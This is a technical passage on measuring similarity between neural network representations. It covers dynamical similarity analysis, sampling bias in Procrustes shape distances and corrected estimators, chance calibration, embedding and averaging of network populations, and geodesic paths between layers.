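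Whether this counts against DSA depends on the research question. A researcher asking whether two networks use the same recurrent mechanism may want to ignore both noise level and geometry. Causal distance ignores only rotations and reflections of the neurons' activity, so it would generally be positive between two memory networks with the same dynamics but differently shaped trajectories. It is better suited to asking whether two networks produce the same distribution of paths. The diffusion experiment was also a difficult test for DSA because DSA fits one fixed rule to the whole trajectory, while the denoising rule changes from step to step.

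### The limits of covariances

Like the Gaussian version of stochastic shape distance, causal distance uses only means and covariances. Suppose a neuron's first response z is drawn from a standard Gaussian and its second is (z² − 1)/√2. The second response also has mean 0 and variance 1, and it is uncorrelated with the first. The causal distance between this neuron and one with two independent standard Gaussian responses is therefore zero, even though the first response determines the second only in this neuron.

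The covariance matrix also grows quickly. For 100 neurons and 50 time steps, it has 5,000 rows and about 12.5 million distinct entries, compared with 252,500 for separate covariances at each time step. Computing its Cholesky factor takes about 42 billion operations, which is manageable. Recording enough trials is harder, since a sample covariance of this size is singular unless it is computed from more than 5,000 trials. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues suggest assuming a linear dynamical system or a covariance that changes smoothly over time. Either assumption reduces the number of trials needed but restricts the dynamics or noise that the comparison can detect.

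### Extensions since 2025

*InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) directly separates recurrent dynamics from input drive when the inputs have been recorded. It fits a model with one matrix for the effect of the current state and another for the effect of the input, then compares systems on each effect separately. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) applies the method to reinforcement learning networks whose input consists of the current observation, the previous action and the previous reward. The method cannot be used this way when the inputs are unknown, as they often are in brain recordings.

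DSA is also slow. One comparison took Ostrow and colleagues between 30 seconds and a few minutes on a GPU. At 30 seconds each, the 1,770 pairs in the diffusion experiment would take almost 15 hours. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) introduces a faster version and tests it on simulated systems and recurrent networks.

Other methods compare models of the systems' dynamics. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) learns a smooth, invertible map between the equations of two systems. This map allows bending as well as rotation, but the method requires a model of each system. *A Spectral-Grassmann Wasserstein metric for operator representations of dynamical systems* (2025) uses optimal transport to compare the eigenvalues and eigenspaces of fitted linear models.

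Research on the adapted Bures distance has also exposed a problem with representing a process only by its covariance matrix. Gunasingam and Wong consider two single-neuron processes, (z₁, 2z₁ + z₂) and (z₁, −2z₁ + z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard Gaussian values that arise at steps 1 and 2. The adapted distance between the processes is 2, and the best matching flips the sign of z₁ in one of them. The process halfway along the resulting path is (0, 2z₁ + z₂). Its first response is always zero, yet the noise from step 1 accounts for four fifths of the variance at step 2. This cannot be seen from the covariance matrix, which would be the same if all the noise arose at step 2.

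The description of a process in *The geometry of the adapted Bures–Wasserstein space* includes when each piece of noise arises, even if the responses do not reveal that timing. *Adapted Wasserstein Barycenters of Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses the same kind of description to define averages of several processes.

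## How many inputs are needed to estimate a shape distance?

A shape distance can be calculated exactly for a fixed list of inputs. But researchers usually want the distance over a whole class of inputs, such as natural images, and can only test a sample. The distance measured on a sample tends to be too small, even if the responses contain no noise, so unrelated networks can look alike.

The true distance is the distance that unlimited inputs would give. The plug-in estimator replaces the true covariances in the formula for this distance with sample covariances. This is the same as computing Procrustes distance on the M sampled inputs and dividing by √M.

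### Why unrelated networks look similar

Suppose two networks have one neuron each, and the two neurons respond independently. Their true covariance is zero, but in a sample of M inputs it will be slightly positive or negative by chance. The only possible alignments are to keep a neuron's sign or flip it, and the best alignment always makes the covariance positive, so the apparent similarity averages about 0.8/√M instead of zero. With N neurons, a rotation has N(N − 1)/2 free parameters that can fit chance correlations.

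The same bias affects related networks. Because the nuclear norm is convex, the norm of an average is never larger than the average of the norms. The sample cross-covariance averages to the true one over many samples, so its nuclear norm is on average at least as large as the true value.

For independent Gaussian responses, we can calculate the size of the error. Suppose each network has N neurons and every response has mean 0 and variance 1. Each entry of XᵀY/M averages M products with mean 0 and variance 1, so it is roughly Gaussian with variance 1/M. The singular values of a large random matrix of this kind follow the quarter-circle law: their density is shaped like a quarter of a circle (or ellipse) between 0 and 2√(N/M), with mean (8/3π)√(N/M). The nuclear norm is N times this mean. Since ‖X‖²/M and ‖Y‖²/M are both about N, the apparent cosine shape similarity is

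cos θ ≈ (8/3π)√(N/M) ≈ 0.85√(N/M).

This approximation requires M to be much larger than N. If there are at least as many neurons as inputs, the result for large networks is 1 − M/(4N) instead. For two unrelated networks of 100 neurons, the figures are:

| Inputs | Apparent cosine similarity | Apparent angle |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.88 | 29° |
| 100 | 0.75 | 41° |
| 200 | 0.57 | 55° |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 75° |
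| 10,000 | 0.085 | 85° |
| Unlimited | 0 | 90° |

The similarity approaches 1 when neurons far outnumber inputs because independent responses in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length. All the points in each cloud are then about the same distance apart, so a rotation can match any two such clouds.

Reducing the chance similarity to 0.05 takes about 290 inputs per neuron. Fewer are enough if a few directions account for most of the variance in the responses, unless whitening has equalized the variance across directions.

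### Bounds on the error

Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, prove an upper and a lower bound on how far the plug-in estimator can be from the truth. They assume that responses are centred and that no response is longer than B√N, which holds if B is the maximum activity of a neuron. Let d be the true Procrustes distance and d̂ the plug-in estimate. The upper bound holds with high probability for any two networks. Apart from smaller terms, it is

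|d̂² − d²|/N ≤ 2B²N√log(2N) / √M.

The lower bound comes from an example in which every neuron independently responds with B or −B. As N grows, with M much larger still, the error approaches

|d̂² − d²|/N = (16B²/3π)√(N/M).

| | Error grows like | Inputs needed to halve the error | Inputs needed if neurons double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | N/√M | 4 times as many | About 4 times as many |
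| Lower bound | √N/√M | 4 times as many | Twice as many |

Both bounds shrink as 1/√M, so no general guarantee can have the error shrink faster. They differ by a factor of √N, apart from the logarithm. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in a short conference version with the same title, write that doubling the dimensionality requires four times as many inputs, but the upper bound shows only that four times as many are enough.

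A simpler argument closes most of the gap for the average error. The sample cross-covariance averages M independent terms, each with squared Frobenius norm at most B⁴N², so the expected squared Frobenius norm of its error is at most B⁴N²/M. The nuclear norm is at most √N times the Frobenius norm, so the expected error in the nuclear norm is at most B²N√N/√M. This adds at most 2B²√(N/M) to the error in d̂² per neuron, compared with about 1.7B²√(N/M) in the worst-case example. Errors in the two networks' total variances add at most B²/√M. Doubling the neurons therefore requires about twice as many inputs, not four times as many, to keep the same guarantee.

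For 100 neurons, 10,000 inputs and B = 1, the published upper bound is about 4.6, which is uninformative because the squared distance per neuron can never exceed 2. The simpler argument limits the average error to 0.21, and the error in the worst-case example is 0.17.

### Reducing the bias

Xiong and colleagues prove that squared Procrustes distance has no unbiased estimator. When each network has one neuron, the nuclear norm in the distance is the absolute value of the covariance, which has a sharp corner at zero. If there are finitely many possible inputs, the average result of any estimator based on M random inputs is a polynomial in the probabilities of those inputs, so it cannot reproduce this corner.

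Pospisil and colleagues instead developed an estimator that lets the user limit the bias. Let Σ be the true cross-covariance and λ₁, λ₂ and so on the eigenvalues of ΣΣᵀ, which are the squares of Σ's singular values. The nuclear norm is the sum of the √λᵢ. The method estimates it in three steps:

1. Estimate the moments W_p = Σᵢ λᵢᵖ without bias. For W₁, take two different inputs, multiply the inner product of their responses in the first network by the inner product in the second, and average over pairs of inputs. The plug-in calculation also pairs each input with itself, which adds products that are never negative. Higher moments work similarly, using 2p different inputs for W_p.
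2. Approximate the square root by a polynomial, √λ ≈ γ₀ + γ₁λ + … + γ_Pλᴾ. Adding this up over the eigenvalues gives ‖Σ‖∗ ≈ γ₀N + γ₁W₁ + … + γ_PW_P.
3. Choose the coefficients γ. With the eigenvalues scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bias is at most N times the largest gap between the square root and the polynomial. An optimiser minimises the square of this maximum bias plus the variance, while keeping the bias below the user's limit. Bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on inputs resampled with replacement, provides the variance.

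A stricter limit on bias increases the variance. The best linear approximation to the square root is λ + 1/8, with an error of up to 1/8 for each eigenvalue. A closer approximation requires higher moments, which are harder to estimate from a small sample.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard deviations plus the maximum bias on either side of the estimate. Dividing its endpoints by the square root of the product of the two networks' total variances gives an interval for cosine shape similarity.

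### Results on simulated and real responses

In simulations with Gaussian responses, the plug-in estimator overestimated similarity when the true value was low, and this bias grew quickly with the number of neurons. The moment estimator had much less bias but varied more from sample to sample. Its 95% intervals missed the true value in only 2.3% of simulations, so they were wider than necessary. The moment estimator used the true variances in these simulations, but a researcher would have to estimate them.

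Pospisil and colleagues then used recordings from the visual cortex of mice that saw each of 2,800 natural images twice. The signal was about a tenth as strong as the noise, so they kept the 80 most reliable neurons in each of seven recordings and compared groups of 40. To test the estimators against known answers, they constructed one comparison with a true similarity of 0 and another with a true similarity of 1.

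| Comparison | Images | True similarity | Plug-in estimator | Moment estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different neurons, different images | 400 | 0 | Too high | Close to 0 |
| Same neurons, separate showings | 400 | 1 | Close to 1 | Too low, with intervals covering almost the whole range |
| Different neurons, same images | 400 | Unknown | Higher than the moment estimator | About 0.5, with intervals from 0 to 1 |
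| Different neurons, same images | About 2,800 | Unknown | – | Probably between 0.25 and 0.75 |

The moment estimator did worse than the plug-in estimator when the true similarity was 1, but clearly better for unrelated groups. Chance correlations can hardly raise a similarity that is already at its maximum, so the plug-in estimator has little bias there, while the moment estimator still has approximation error and extra variance. The final interval corresponds to angles from about 41 to 76 degrees, so even 2,800 images gave only a rough estimate of the distance between two groups of 40 neurons.

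Artificial networks can be run on enough inputs to come close to the true value. Pospisil and colleagues compared 100 randomly chosen neurons from the second-to-last layers of two ResNet-50 image classifiers and used 432,064 images to establish the true similarity. On small samples, the plug-in estimate was up to three times too high, and this bias fell slowly as they added images. The moment estimator had little bias even on the smallest samples, but again varied more.

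### False differences from dimensionality

The bias can change how pairs of networks rank by similarity, because it depends on their effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variance. The usual measure is the participation ratio defined earlier, applied to one network's covariance matrix. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated networks that each have 10 equally strong directions have an apparent similarity of about 0.085, while two unrelated networks with 100 such directions each have an apparent similarity of about 0.27. A training method that raised the dimensionality from 10 to 100 would therefore seem to make the networks more alike, even if they remained unrelated.

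The direction of the error is hard to predict for real networks. Pospisil and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons from the two ResNets and estimated each similarity from 50 images. The bias tended to be smaller for sets with higher effective dimensionality (a correlation of −0.31), the reverse of the pattern for unrelated networks. This may be because the true similarity also differed between sets, and a higher true similarity leaves less room for upward bias.

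Researchers therefore can't correct a ranking just by assuming that wider or higher-dimensional networks have inflated scores. They can measure effective dimensionality alongside similarity, but that measurement has its own sampling bias. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the participation ratio is strongly biased with few inputs or neurons, and provides a corrected estimator.

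### Repeated trials

Noise in the responses usually makes networks look less similar. Independent noise does not change the true cross-covariance between two networks, but it adds to each network's total variance, which is in the denominator of the cosine. If the noise has ten times the variance of the signal, two identical networks have a cosine similarity of 1/11, or 0.09, even with unlimited inputs. A small sample makes networks look more similar, so the two errors can partly cancel and produce a plausible score.

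Two responses to each input are enough to correct the total variance. Multiplying each neuron's first response by its second and averaging over inputs removes the noise, because the noise in the first response is independent of the noise in the second. Pospisil and colleagues use this correction with both estimators. It does not remove the bias from having too few inputs. (Here the noise is a nuisance, whereas stochastic shape distances compare the noise itself.)

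Repeating an input takes up recording time that could go to new inputs. Xiong and colleagues show that an unbiased estimate of the Euclidean distance between kernel matrices requires a second response to each input only if neurons share noise, as they often do in the brain. Nobody has proved an equivalent result for Procrustes distance, which has no unbiased estimator even without noise.

### Unrecorded neurons

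Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, but electrodes pick up only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region. If the goal is to compare two whole regions, recording too few neurons makes them look less similar than they are, and adding inputs does not correct this.

For example, suppose two animals have identical neural populations whose activity consists of D equally strong, independent response patterns, and each neuron mixes these patterns at random. A researcher records N neurons from each animal with unlimited inputs. The calculation for unrelated networks applies, with D in place of M. The true cosine similarity is 1, but if N is at least D, the estimate is about 1 − D/(4N). With 100 patterns, recording 100 neurons per animal gives about 0.75, and recording 500 gives about 0.95. If N is smaller than D, the estimate is lower still, at about 0.57 for 50 neurons.

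Most research on this problem concerns CKA. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, studied the version of CKA that already corrects for a limited number of inputs. If γ is the participation ratio of each full population and Q the number of neurons recorded from each, this version shrinks the true CKA by a factor of about

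1 / (1 + (γ − 1)/Q).

With γ = 100 and Q = 50, identical populations get a score of 0.34. The corrected estimator leaves out terms that pair a neuron with itself, just as the moment estimator leaves out terms that pair an input with itself. A small bias remains because CKA is a ratio.

*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) traces the underestimate in CKA and CCA to the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. As the number of recorded neurons falls, the weaker eigenvectors mix with one another and stop resembling those of the full population. The paper's correction assumes that the population's eigenvalues follow a power law, estimates how much mixing to expect, and searches for the population similarity that best explains the data. It can recover only the strongest eigenvectors, and it depends on the power law being right.

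Bertram and colleagues found that about 5% of the neurons in several biological datasets, even when chosen at random, were enough to keep CKA and RSA close to their maximum. We would expect this if a few patterns dominate the activity. But a subset shares neurons and noise with the recording it comes from, so this test is easier than comparing two animals.

Xiong and colleagues give the clearest advice on balancing inputs against neurons, although again for the Euclidean distance between kernel matrices. They prove an upper bound on their estimator's variance that depends on the number of inputs, M, and the numbers of neurons, N_X and N_Y, only through the sum 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y. With 50 neurons per network, increasing the inputs from 1,000 to 10,000 reduces this sum by only about 2%. They recommend using similar numbers of inputs and neurons if adding either takes about the same effort.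 That advice does not carry over directly to plug-in Procrustes distance, because 100 inputs and 100 neurons can give unrelated networks a similarity of 0.75.

### Correcting for chance

A researcher can estimate the chance level without a formula by randomly reordering the rows of Y, which matches each response in X with the response to some other input. Both clouds keep their shape and dimensionality, and any remaining similarity is due to chance.

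Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used this method to test the claim that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, become more similar as they grow. They set a threshold τ at about the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores and converted each raw score s into

max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

A perfect score stays at 1, and a score at or below the threshold τ becomes 0. With τ = 0.75, a raw score of 0.80 becomes 0.20.

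Earlier studies often compared every layer of one network with every layer of another and reported the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so they have more chances of a high score. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers, search for the best match again, and calibrate the original best score against the best scores from the shuffled data.

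The study compared language and vision models on 1,024 image-text pairs. For Procrustes, it used 12 language models and four vision models from one family. Calibration reduced the correlation between Procrustes similarity and the language model's capability from 0.89 to 0.39. For linear CKA on a larger set of models, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of shared nearest neighbours, it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84.

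Their Procrustes score, 1 − d/‖Y‖, differs from cosine shape similarity and depends on the relative norms of the two representations. When the norms are equal, it equals 1 − √(2 − 2 cos θ). Unrelated Gaussian responses would then score about 0.75 with eight neurons per input, the highest ratio in the study. Much of the raw trend could therefore come from larger models having wider layers.

The calibrated result is a good reason not to trust the raw Procrustes trend, but it is weaker evidence that large models do not converge in overall shape. A correlation of 0.39 is still positive, and in wide layers the chance level is close to a perfect score. The nearest-neighbour measure has a chance level of only about 0.01, so it can detect smaller real similarities. Running many more inputs through the same models would show whether the Procrustes trend returns once the chance level is low.

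### Checking an estimate

A researcher can check a shape distance as follows:

1. Recompute the distance on random subsets of the inputs, such as an eighth, a quarter and half of them. If it is still rising at the full sample, the true distance is probably larger. If quadrupling the inputs halves the cosine similarity, the similarity may be entirely due to chance.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network at least 200 times, the minimum that Gröger and colleagues recommend, and repeat the whole analysis each time, including any search over layers. If the inputs come in groups, such as frames from the same video, use shuffles that preserve the groups.
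3. For brain recordings, use two responses per input to estimate each network's total variance. Then repeat the analysis with fewer neurons. If the similarity changes steadily, the result describes the recorded neurons better than the whole region.
4. Report an interval that includes bias as well as variance, along with M, N and the effective dimensionality. Bootstrapping the plug-in estimate is not enough, because it can produce a narrow interval around the wrong value. The moment estimator's interval includes both kinds of error, and if it runs from 0 to 1, the data do not determine the distance.

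## How are whole populations of networks embedded, clustered and averaged?

To study a collection of networks, a researcher first computes a table of shape distances between all pairs. For n networks there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 2,000 networks give 1,999,000 distances.

Some methods work directly from this table. Hierarchical clustering builds its tree from it, and nearest-neighbour prediction guesses a property of one network from the networks closest to it, as Duong and colleagues did with 1,800 variational autoencoders. Regression and PCA instead need a list of coordinates for each network. Williams and colleagues obtain these by multidimensional scaling (MDS), which gives network i a vector yᵢ with L coordinates and adjusts the vectors to reduce

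Σ (θᵢⱼ − ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs and θᵢⱼ is the angular shape distance. The researcher chooses L. The search usually starts from random positions, so two runs can end with different vectors.

### Why the vectors are only approximate

Shape distances are measured along a curved space, like distances between cities on the Earth's surface, and no flat map can preserve them all. Four networks with one neuron each show the problem. With three inputs, centring confines each neuron's responses to a plane, and scaling to norm 1 leaves only a direction. Networks 1 to 4 have directions of 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Flipping a neuron's sign does not count as a difference, so 180 degrees is equivalent to 0, and network 4 is 45 degrees from network 1. The networks therefore form a loop in which each is 45 degrees from its two neighbours and 90 degrees from the one opposite.

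Networks 1 and 3 are 90 degrees apart, and networks 2 and 4 are each 45 degrees from both of them. In a flat space, however many dimensions it has, a point 45 units from both network 1 and network 3 must lie halfway between them. Networks 2 and 4 would therefore have to be at the same point, although they are 90 degrees from each other.

Williams and colleagues measure the distortion of a pair by comparing its true distance with its embedded distance and dividing the larger by the smaller. A ratio of 1.05 means a distortion of 5%. The best arrangement of the four networks is a square with sides of 53.5 and diagonals of 75.7, which distorts every distance by 19%.

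Shape analysts often use a tangent-space embedding instead, which is a flat map centred on one reference shape. Let Z₀ be the reference and Z another network, both with norm 1 and with Z rotated to match Z₀. Its vector is

V = (θ / sin θ)(Z − Z₀ cos θ).

This vector has length θ, so distances from the reference are exact. Distances between two other networks are approximate, and the error grows with their distance from the reference. With network 1 as the reference, network 2 is at +45, network 4 is at −45, and network 3 could be at either +90 or −90. At +90, network 3 would be 135 from network 4, three times the true distance. MDS spreads the error over all pairs and needs no reference.

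### Mouse brain regions

For the 48 mouse brain regions used to test the triangle inequality, an embedding in about 20 dimensions distorted 95% of the distances by roughly 5% or less. A two-dimensional embedding distorted them far more. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend embedding in 20 dimensions and using PCA to plot the result. They found that using MDS to embed directly in two dimensions gave a visibly different map. PCA has the advantage that it can only shrink distances, so regions far apart in the plot are also far apart in the embedding, but regions that look close may still differ in the other 18 dimensions.

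The first principal component separated cortical from subcortical regions, and layers of the same cortical area, such as the primary visual cortex, lay close together. Williams and colleagues then used the vectors to predict each region's anatomical hierarchy score, which other researchers had derived from the wiring between regions. Of the 31 regions with a score, they excluded two as outliers and fitted a kernel regression, a flexible nonlinear method, to the other 29. They repeated the fit on 100 MDS solutions to see how much the result depended on the embedding.

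That check does not test for overfitting. A flexible regression with 20 coordinates for each of 29 regions could fit many sets of scores, and Williams and colleagues do not mention testing it on held-out regions. The regression is therefore weaker evidence than the map for a link between visual responses and anatomy.

Smoothing the recordings can also make unrelated regions look similar. Before computing distances, the study smoothed each neuron's activity over time with a Gaussian whose standard deviation was 20 film frames. If a neuron fired at random, 1,600 frames smoothed this way would contain only about 30 independent values. Neighbouring frames would therefore have similar responses in any two regions, even unrelated ones. The control shuffled the frames separately for each region, which removes this similarity along with any real one. Shifting one recording in time relative to the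 other would be a fairer control. However, smoothing alone does not explain why anatomical neighbours were closest together, since every region was smoothed in the same way.

### Image classifiers

Williams and colleagues also embedded the 2,000 NAS-Bench-101 classifiers, using responses to the CIFAR-10 test images at five layers. (The main text gives the number of images as 10⁵, but the test set has 10,000, as the paper states elsewhere.) They compared layers with the channel-only metric for convolutional networks. About 20 dimensions were again enough to keep the distortion to at most about 10% for 95% of the distances.

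Each layer had its own embedding, so they rotated the five sets of vectors to match one another as closely as possible. This is Procrustes alignment again, with one row per network instead of one per input. Networks that were close together in a middle layer also tended to be close in the other four.

The vectors also predicted test accuracy. Williams and colleagues fitted regressions to 80% of the networks, used 10% to choose the settings and tested on the remaining 10%. Even the first layer predicted accuracy moderately well, which surprised them because that layer has the same design in every network and differs only through training. A network design that trains well could produce both a characteristic first layer and high accuracy, so this does not show that the first layer's geometry causes the accuracy.

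### Averaging networks

An average network would be useful as a reference point or as the centre of a cluster. Averaging the raw activation matrices doesn't work, because their columns don't correspond. Generalized Procrustes analysis, which John Gower published in 1975, solves this by aligning all the networks to a common mean. The matrices X₁ to Xₙ are first centred, padded with zeros to the same width and usually scaled to norm 1. Then:

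1. Choose a starting mean X̄, such as one of the networks.
2. Rotate each Xᵢ to match X̄ as closely as possible, using the singular value decomposition.
3. Replace X̄ with the average of the rotated matrices.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until X̄ barely changes.

The procedure reduces the total squared distance

Σᵢ ‖XᵢQᵢ − X̄‖².

Step 2 finds the best rotations for the current mean, and step 3 finds the best mean for the current rotations, so neither step can increase the total.

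In a flat space, the ordinary average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the data. A Fréchet mean is the point with this property in any metric space. With the best rotation, ‖XᵢQᵢ − X̄‖ is the Procrustes distance between Xᵢ and X̄, so generalized Procrustes analysis is a search for a Fréchet mean. The duality with Bures distance gives the same mean in terms of kernel matrices, provided that X̄ has enough columns. *Large Sample Theory for Bures-Wasserstein Barycentres* (2023) credits Agueh and Carlier with linking this mean, or barycentre, to a fixed-point equation:

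K̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ (K̄^½ Kᵢ K̄^½)^½.

Because K̄ appears on both sides, the equation generally has to be solved by iteration. If the kernel matrices share their eigenvectors, each eigenvalue of K̄ can be found directly by averaging the square roots of the corresponding eigenvalues and squaring the result. For example, corresponding eigenvalues of 4 and 1 give 1.5² = 2.25, slightly less than their ordinary average of 2.5.

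Fréchet means also allow clustering without building a tree, by alternately assigning objects to the nearest centre and recomputing the centres. *Covariance-based soft clustering of functional data based on the Wasserstein-Procrustes metric* (2022) uses this approach with weighted means, so that each covariance can belong partly to several clusters. The same method would work on kernel matrices.

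### What can go wrong with a mean

The algorithm can settle on poor rotations. Suppose three networks have one neuron each, two of the neurons respond identically, and the third has a correlation of 0.2 with them. The best mean leaves all three signs as they are, for a total squared distance of 1.07. Suppose instead that the third neuron's sign is reversed in the recording, and the algorithm starts from the average of the raw responses. The reversed neuron makes up a third of that average, so it correlates positively with the average even though it correlates negatively with the other two neurons. Step 2 leaves it reversed, and the total stays at 1.60. Starting from one of the two identical networks would correct the sign. Running the algorithm from several networks and keeping the result with the lowest total helps avoid such results and takes little extra computation.

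Masarotto and colleagues describe another algorithm, which averages optimal transport maps instead of rotated matrices. In finite dimensions it converges to the unique mean if at least one of the matrices is invertible, and in their simulations it depended less on the starting point. Centred kernel matrices are never invertible, because their rows sum to zero. The guarantee still applies within the space of centred responses if at least one network's responses to the M inputs span M − 1 independent directions, but that requires at least M − 1 neurons, and most studies use more inputs than neurons.

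Without that condition, many means can be equally good. Networks A and B from the comparison with CKA share one strong pattern, and each has a hundred weak patterns of its own. One of their means pairs each weak pattern of A with one of B and averages the two, which gives 101 active directions. Another keeps all two hundred weak patterns at half strength, which gives 201. Both means are the same distance from A and from B, so the data can't determine the dimensionality of the mean.

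Neither mean is typical of the pair. Each has a total variance of 150, compared with 200 for A and for B, because averaging weakens whatever the networks do not share. Masarotto and colleagues prove that the mean's total variance never exceeds the average of the individual variances. A trained network might not be able to produce the averaged responses, so it is safer to use a mean as a reference point than as an example of a network.

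### Using the mean as a shared space

The rotations from generalized Procrustes analysis map each network into a shared space, so they can also be used to compare networks' responses to new inputs directly. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) tested this on 21 supervised image models. For each of 5,000 images not used in the alignment, they checked whether one model's response was nearest to another model's response to the same image. Every model's success rate was between 64% and 87%, compared with 0.02% by chance.

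Success at this task does not require the shapes to match closely. The average correlation between models along each dimension of the shared space was 0.35 to 0.53, so the models did not share most of the variance along a typical dimension.

Saha and colleagues also aligned two language models with two image models that had never been trained on captions. They used 800 image-caption pairs to find the rotations and tested them on another 200. Given a caption, the shared space ranked the right image first 54.0% of the time, compared with 52.5% for CLIP, a model trained on large numbers of image-caption pairs. CLIP did better at finding the right caption for an image, at 58.0% compared with 41.5% for the shared space.

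Aligning models in a shared space takes one rotation per model instead of a map for every pair. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026) finds that the shared space gives a more consistent reference than pairwise maps, but that generalized CCA, which looks for directions that are correlated across all the models, is better at retrieving matching items. Rotations must carry over every direction in proportion to its strength, including strong ones that are poorly correlated across models.

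Mapping between networks through a mean also works poorly when the networks have little in common. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026), the shared space helped only at the final layer. In the middle half of the networks, retrieval accuracy was 0.26 to 0.40 through the mean, compared with 0.56 to 0.67 with direct pairwise maps.

### Agreement on single inputs

A shape distance summarises a set of inputs in one number, but the alignment behind it also gives a residual for each input. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, used these residuals to study which images different vision models represent similarly. They aligned four large vision transformers on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and measured how far each model's response to an image lay from the mean response. The image's dispersion is the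 average of these distances over the four models.

They then compared the vision models with language models given the images' captions. They measured alignment with a version of CKA that counts only each item's ten nearest neighbours. Alignment was up to twice as high for low-dispersion images as for random or high-dispersion ones. Removing the quarter of the images with the highest dispersion raised alignment for every pairing of the four vision models with twelve language models, and removing the lowest quarter reduced it.

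Two of the four vision models were versions of CLIP, so the mean may lean towards models that learned from captions. Hosseini and colleagues partly addressed this by leaving out each model in turn. Dispersion among the other three still predicted how far the omitted model was from their mean, with correlations from 0.21 for DINOv2, which learns from images alone, to 0.43 for CLIP.

The size of the responses is harder to rule out as an explanation. An image whose response lies near the centre of every model's cloud has a small residual even if the response's direction differs between models, and leaving out a model does not remove this effect. Saha and colleagues avoid the problem by using cosine similarity, which ignores size, to score agreement on images held out from the alignment. Their scores ranked images similarly across different groups of trained models, but the ranking from untrained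 networks was largely unrelated to these. Images with high agreement were mostly clear, typical examples of their category.

### Layers as steps along a path

Besides an average, shape space has shortest paths, called geodesics. For two matrices of norm 1, with Y rotated by Q to match X, the point a fraction t of the way along the path is

[sin((1 − t)θ) X + sin(tθ) YQ] / sin θ.

Every point on the path is a possible set of responses. Some metrics have no such paths. For example, if any two different networks were exactly 1 apart, there would be no points between them.

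Lange and colleagues treat the layers of a network as points on a path from the input pixels to the correct labels. For their main results, on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, they use the arccosine of CKA as the distance. They include shape metrics in the appendix for comparison.

Training did not straighten the path, although they had expected it to. The angle between successive steps, which would be 180 degrees on a straight path, began slightly above 90 degrees and moved towards 90 during training. Only the later layers moved noticeably towards the labels. On average, each 0.1 radians of progress came with about 0.3 radians of sideways movement, so a typical step pointed about 72 degrees away from the goal. ResNets of different widths and depths followed similar paths when each layer's position was measured as a fraction of the network's depth. In VGG networks, which have no skip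 connections, progress depended more on the absolute number of layers.

Right angles are common between random directions in a high-dimensional space, but this does not explain why training brought the angles closer to 90 degrees. Lange and colleagues suggest that the metrics may not reflect how hard it is to compute one representation from another, that networks may be inefficient, or that a single layer may be unable to move along the shortest path. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

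### How data augmentation moves a representation

Paths can also connect separately trained networks. He and colleagues trained networks with different types and strengths of data augmentation, which alters training images, for example by rotating or cropping them, to make a classifier more robust. They measured the angular shape distance between the networks on the same 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 test images and visualized the distances using MDS with 200 dimensions followed by PCA. As the opening section described, networks trained with increasing noise formed an orderly path once their representations were aligned.

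To judge the size of these changes, they compared two distances in the second-to-last layer: the distance between networks trained with and without augmentation from the same random seed, and the distance between networks trained in the same way from different seeds. For patches of Gaussian noise, the distances were similar until the noise strength reached about 0.2, after which augmentation had a larger effect than changing the seed. The pattern held for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, each with three seeds.

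He and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 with eight types of augmentation, each at four strengths. They used the tangent vectors V defined above to measure the angle between the geodesics that run from the network trained without augmentation to two differently augmented networks. The average angles ranged from about 60 to 81 degrees. Random directions in a space with millions of dimensions would be almost exactly perpendicular, so He and colleagues suggest that the smaller angles could reflect a real similarity between augmentations.

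But 90 degrees may be the wrong baseline, because all the geodesics start from the same network and each has to undo that network's random peculiarities. Three networks that differ only by independent random variation are equally far apart, so they form an equilateral triangle, whose angles are 60 degrees. The seed comparison suggests that a weak augmentation can change a network about as much as a new seed does, so angles between 60 and 90 degrees could arise even if the augmentations had nothing in common. Measuring the same angles between networks retrained without augmentation would give a better baseline.

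Differences among the angles are more informative, because every pair shares the same starting point. Related augmentations, such as those that change an image's geometry, tended somewhat to group together. Pairs with wider angles also gained more accuracy when He and colleagues averaged their predictions, as one would expect if the networks made different mistakes.

### The cost of comparing every pair

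Doubling the number of networks roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The NAS-Bench-101 study took 260 core-years of computation, including pilot runs and experiments that did not appear in the paper. It made roughly 10 million comparisons across five layers, so each comparison averaged at most about 14 minutes of core time. For the widest grid, the data contain 1.3 billion numbers per network (10,000 images × 1,024 positions × 128 channels), or about 10 terabytes for 2,000 networks at four bytes per number.

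Aligning n networks to one mean takes only n alignments per round. This requires much less computation than filling the full table of pairwise distances, so it is better when the analysis needs only a mean or a shared space. After this alignment, the distance between two networks is at least as large as their true Procrustes distance, because the rotations that best match them to the mean may not be the ones that best match them to each other.

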